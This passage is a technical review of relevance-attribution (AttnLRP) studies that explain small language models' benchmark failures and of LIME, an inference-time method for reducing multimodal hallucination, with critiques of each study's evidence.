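| IFEval | 21 | 18 | 71% | 39% |
| MATH | 16 | 5 | 50% | 40% |
| EvalPlus, before discussion | 19 | 12 | 47% | 58% |
| EvalPlus, after discussion | 34 | 24 | 88% | 83% |

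The first three rows add up to 35 explained cases out of 56, only one more than the 34 explained by token scores in a set of almost the same size and make-up. The graphs may therefore have added very few explanations. This estimate is rough because the two counts may come from different rounds of labelling.

The scores are clearly least useful for explaining failures on MATH. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then added "0", when the next digit is 1. The context contains all the relevant tokens, and the mistake lies in the multiplication, which a single score per vector can't show. The researchers suggest tracing such errors through individual neurons. In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the start-of-text marker. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias, but the first token tends to get high scores regardless of the text.

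The project page for *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* lists "meaningful failure patterns in the majority of cases" among its findings, but this is true only of the usable cases. If about 60% of those have an explanation, then roughly 13% of the original failures do.

In each explained case, a word that should have mattered has too little relevance, an unhelpful word has too much, or both occur. The researchers call these underweighted and overweighted tokens. Underweighting was the most common type on all four benchmarks. In a separate check of 20 IFEval cases, 14 had only underweighted tokens, one had only overweighted tokens and five had both.

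### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where " and" would have followed the rule. The heat map of token scores shows no negative relevance at "commas" for this model but clearly negative relevance for Qwen3-4B, so the researchers count the failure as a case of underweighting.

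Their comparison of methods on the same error complicates that reading. The gradient norm gives its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If the score for "commas" is positive, the word made a comma more likely. Zhou and colleagues described an error of this kind, in which late attention heads promote words associated with a negated concept. If that happened here, "underweighted" is the wrong description, because the word strongly influenced the output in the wrong direction.

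The paper's example of overweighting has a similar difficulty. The task is to write a function that returns the even digits between two numbers, `a` and `b`, regardless of which is larger. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop at `a` instead of the smaller of the two. The token "(a" in the function's first line had a high positive score in Qwen3-0.6B and a much lower one in Qwen3-8B. The researchers call this token irrelevant, but it names a variable that the code needs. The model seems instead to have copied it too directly.

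### "First" against "«"

In another IFEval case, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then answer it with two product names in double angle brackets. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly, but its next token was "First" instead of "«", probably because it was still copying the prompt, where the next sentence begins with "First". The logit difference was 5.25, so "First" was about 190 times as likely as "«".

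The token scores show a large positive relevance for "First" and substantial negative relevance for "«" and "brackets". The instruction clearly had an effect, so the token scores don't show why the model didn't follow it.

To follow the two sides through the layers, the researchers built a graph of the relevance that passes between neighbouring layers. For the vector $h_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, the amount that comes from position $i$ one layer below is

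$$A_{ji} = h_i^{l-1}\cdot\frac{\partial\,(h_j^{l}\cdot g_j)}{\partial h_i^{l-1}},$$

where $g_j$ is AttnLRP's altered gradient of the target score with respect to $h_j^l$, held constant. In the two-layer "river bank" example, the last vector has a relevance of 2.84, of which 2.00 comes from "river" and 0.84 from "bank" in the layer below. The 0.84 in turn consists of +1.20 from "river" and −0.36 from "bank".

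Doing this for every position takes one backward pass per position and layer. The researchers speed it up by processing several copies of the text at once, each for a different position. With 16 copies, the time for a 252-token text fell from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. At 1,508 tokens, 16 copies took 3.45 seconds while eight took 2.67, so the gain is smaller for long prompts like those in GAIA2. They then remove the weakest connections, keeping 85% of the relevance between layers.

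In the graph for this case, "First" and "«" gain relevance at similar rates in the early layers. At layer 16, relevance from words such as "brackets" is added to "«", raising its absolute relevance from 6.72 to 14.0, above that of "First". But the last position then receives large amounts of relevance from "First" in layers 18, 20 and 23, and from "«" only in layers 22 and 24, so it receives more in total from "First".

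That total had to be larger, since the relevances roughly add up to the target score and the model did choose "First". The graph is more useful for locating the failure. If it is right, the instruction had reached the vector at "«" by layer 16, and copying overrode it only in later layers. The researchers didn't replace any of these vectors to check. Blocking attention from the last position to "First" in layers 18, 20 and 23 would test this directly.

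They also compared the graphs of all 23 cases that token scores had left unexplained. The cases fell into three groups by how relevance built up at the last position, but these groups didn't correspond to where the relevance came from. The largest changes in relevance usually occurred in layers 20 to 26 of 28, so the researchers recommend aiming repairs at the last six to eight layers. This advice seems premature, because relevance at the last position grows with depth anyway, and larger values tend to have larger changes. Here the average rose from 0.66 at the token embedding to 18.85 after the final layer. Also, in the fishing experiments, ablating attention affected the answers only in the first half of the network.

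### Masking the highest-scoring words

To test the token scores, the researchers picked 60 failures at random and masked tokens in each one in order of score until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases where the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient norm | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Fewer than two tokens had to be masked, which is good evidence that the highest-scoring words helped to produce the error. Some of the model's choices may be easy to change, though, so masking random words would have been a useful comparison. The "fix rate" in the last column counts a case as fixed whenever the model's first choice changes, even if the new token is also wrong.

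The test also provides little evidence about underweighted words, the most common type. Masking starts with the words that most favoured the error, so it never reaches a word like "commas" if that word's score is close to zero.

### Larger models and later checkpoints

Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B corrected most of the IFEval errors that Qwen3-0.6B made. To test whether the larger models were following the instructions, the researchers divided each text into the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request and the answer so far. The instruction's average relevance was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones. In cases that the larger models still got wrong, the scores were almost the same at every model size. The researchers conclude that the improvement is genuine.

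Part of this result is arithmetic. If the target score falls from +3 to −3, the relevances must fall by about 6 in total, so some part of the text must become more negative whenever a model corrects an error. The instruction became more negative, which is informative, but so did the other two parts. The larger models could have learned to follow instructions or become better at continuing text in general. They also have more layers and wider vectors, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

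The choice of cases also favours the larger models. Qwen3-0.6B got every case wrong, so even a different model of the same quality would get some of them right. Repeating the analysis on errors that only the larger model makes would show how much of the shift comes from this selection.

In one MATH example, the average relevance over layers changes sign with each increase in model size. It was 0.693 in the 0.6B model, −1.288 at 1.7B, 0.168 at 4B and −0.036 at 8B. The paper's summary describes a simpler trend, in which relevance moves towards negative values as models grow.

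The second comparison follows one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The researchers collected its IFEval errors after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and rescored them at later checkpoints. The average logit difference fell steadily. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with another change between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both changes were mainly in the request and the answer so far, while the relevance of the instruction fell more gradually. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then made the relevance of all three parts more negative, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

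These scores suggest that much of the early improvement came from something other than the instruction. The model may have become less likely to continue a sentence in the most common way, for instance by putting a comma after "halls". Because the architecture stays the same, this comparison is cleaner than the one between model sizes, but all the cases are again errors by the first model in the series.

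### When a low score means an ignored word

The claim that models ignore instructions assumes that a low score means a lack of influence. However, a word can influence the output and still score low, because its score is a sum in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose the word "commas" in an instruction to avoid commas contributes −3 through heads that carry the prohibition and +3 through heads that promote whatever the prompt mentions. Its score is then 0, the same as if no head had attended to it. AttnLRP also loses some relevance at softmax, so it may understate the influence of a word that mainly changes where the model attends.

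Labelling a case also requires deciding how much relevance a word should have had. Two people did this by hand, and before they discussed their definitions they agreed on the type of cause in only 39% of the IFEval cases. The higher agreement figures from after the discussion cover only EvalPlus. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the project's code library, contains no prompts, traces or other data, so outsiders can't check the labels without rebuilding the cases.

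Replacing the word would answer this for a single case. In the comma prompt, one could change "commas" to "emojis" and again measure the logit of the comma minus the logit of " and". If the difference stays the same, the model ignored the word. If it rises, the ban was working but too weak, and if it falls, mentioning commas made the error more likely. The first and third results need different fixes, but both could be labeled "underweighted".

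It is also unclear how much the scores add to what a reader can tell from the prompt. Anyone who sees a comma after a ban on commas would guess that the model had failed to apply the ban. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools by having AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools that read the model's hidden vectors did no better than agents that only read the transcript. These tools weren't relevance scores, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. The same test with AttnLRP heat maps would show whether they help.

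### Raising the relevance of images and sounds

Researchers can also use relevance to change an answer while the model is producing it. Models that take images or audio sometimes describe things that aren't there, an error called multimodal hallucination. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) suspected that such models rely too much on the text. Their method, LIME (unrelated to the older explanation method of that name), raises the relevance of the image or audio tokens before the model chooses each word.

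LIME uses AttnLRP to compute the relevance $R_i$ of every input token. It then adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers by a small amount $\Delta$, which it finds by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\Delta\,\|\,p).$$

$P$ is the set of image or audio tokens, and the sum over $k$ covers all input tokens. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula distinguishes high from low relevance. The first term falls as more of the relevance goes to $P$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes to the model's next-word probabilities, from $p$ to $p_\Delta$. After seven steps of gradient descent, the model generates one token, and LIME discards the adjustment and starts again.

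The next table gives accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, along with two measures of picture descriptions. The first number is without LIME and the second is with it.

| Model | Accuracy on POPE | Sentences with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.8% / 87.9% | 52.0% / 42.7% | 75.2% / 72.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 83.7% / 87.3% | 46.0% / 44.5% | 64.3% / 68.7% |
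| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.3% / 86.4% | 25.6% / 21.2% | 55.1% / 56.5% |

Invented objects became rarer in all three models' descriptions. LLaVA's descriptions also left out more real objects, so part of its reduction may come from describing less. On yes/no questions about sounds, with the absent sounds chosen at random, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.4%.

Allouche and Keshet also varied which tokens gained or lost relevance, using LLaVA and questions about objects that were in the picture.

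| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Raise a random set of tokens | 83.4% |
| Raise all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Lower all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Raise only the part that shows the object | 92.1% |
| Lower only the part that shows the object | 79.8% |

This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because the answers changed in the direction the scores predict. But the random set is an odd control. It was as large as the set of image tokens, and a picture usually supplies far more tokens than a short question, so most of the random set must also have been image tokens. The gain therefore probably comes from taking relevance away from the text.

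When the object is always present, every wrong answer is a "no", so the experiment measures how often the model misses objects, not how often it hallucinates them. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. However, the reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are too low for a set like this, so its make-up is uncertain. The main POPE results do include questions about absent objects, and LLaVA's accuracy on the hardest of these sets rose from 76.0% to 85.5%.

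In a sample of 100 questions, the image's share of the relevance rose by an average of 0.121 where LIME corrected the answer and 0.031 where the answer stayed wrong. But the scores measure relevance to whichever answer the model gave, which in the corrected cases was "no" before the correction and "yes" after it. Some of the larger rise may therefore come from scoring a different answer. Scoring the same logit difference both times, as in the benchmark study, would avoid this.

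LIME takes a lot of computation because it differentiates through the relevance calculation at every step. It made LLaVA produce text 9.4 times more slowly with seven steps and 6.7 times more slowly with five. On the random set of POPE questions, LIME with seven steps reached 90.3% accuracy. MemVR, an earlier method that modifies hidden representations without computing relevance, reached 88.5% and slowed the model by 4%.
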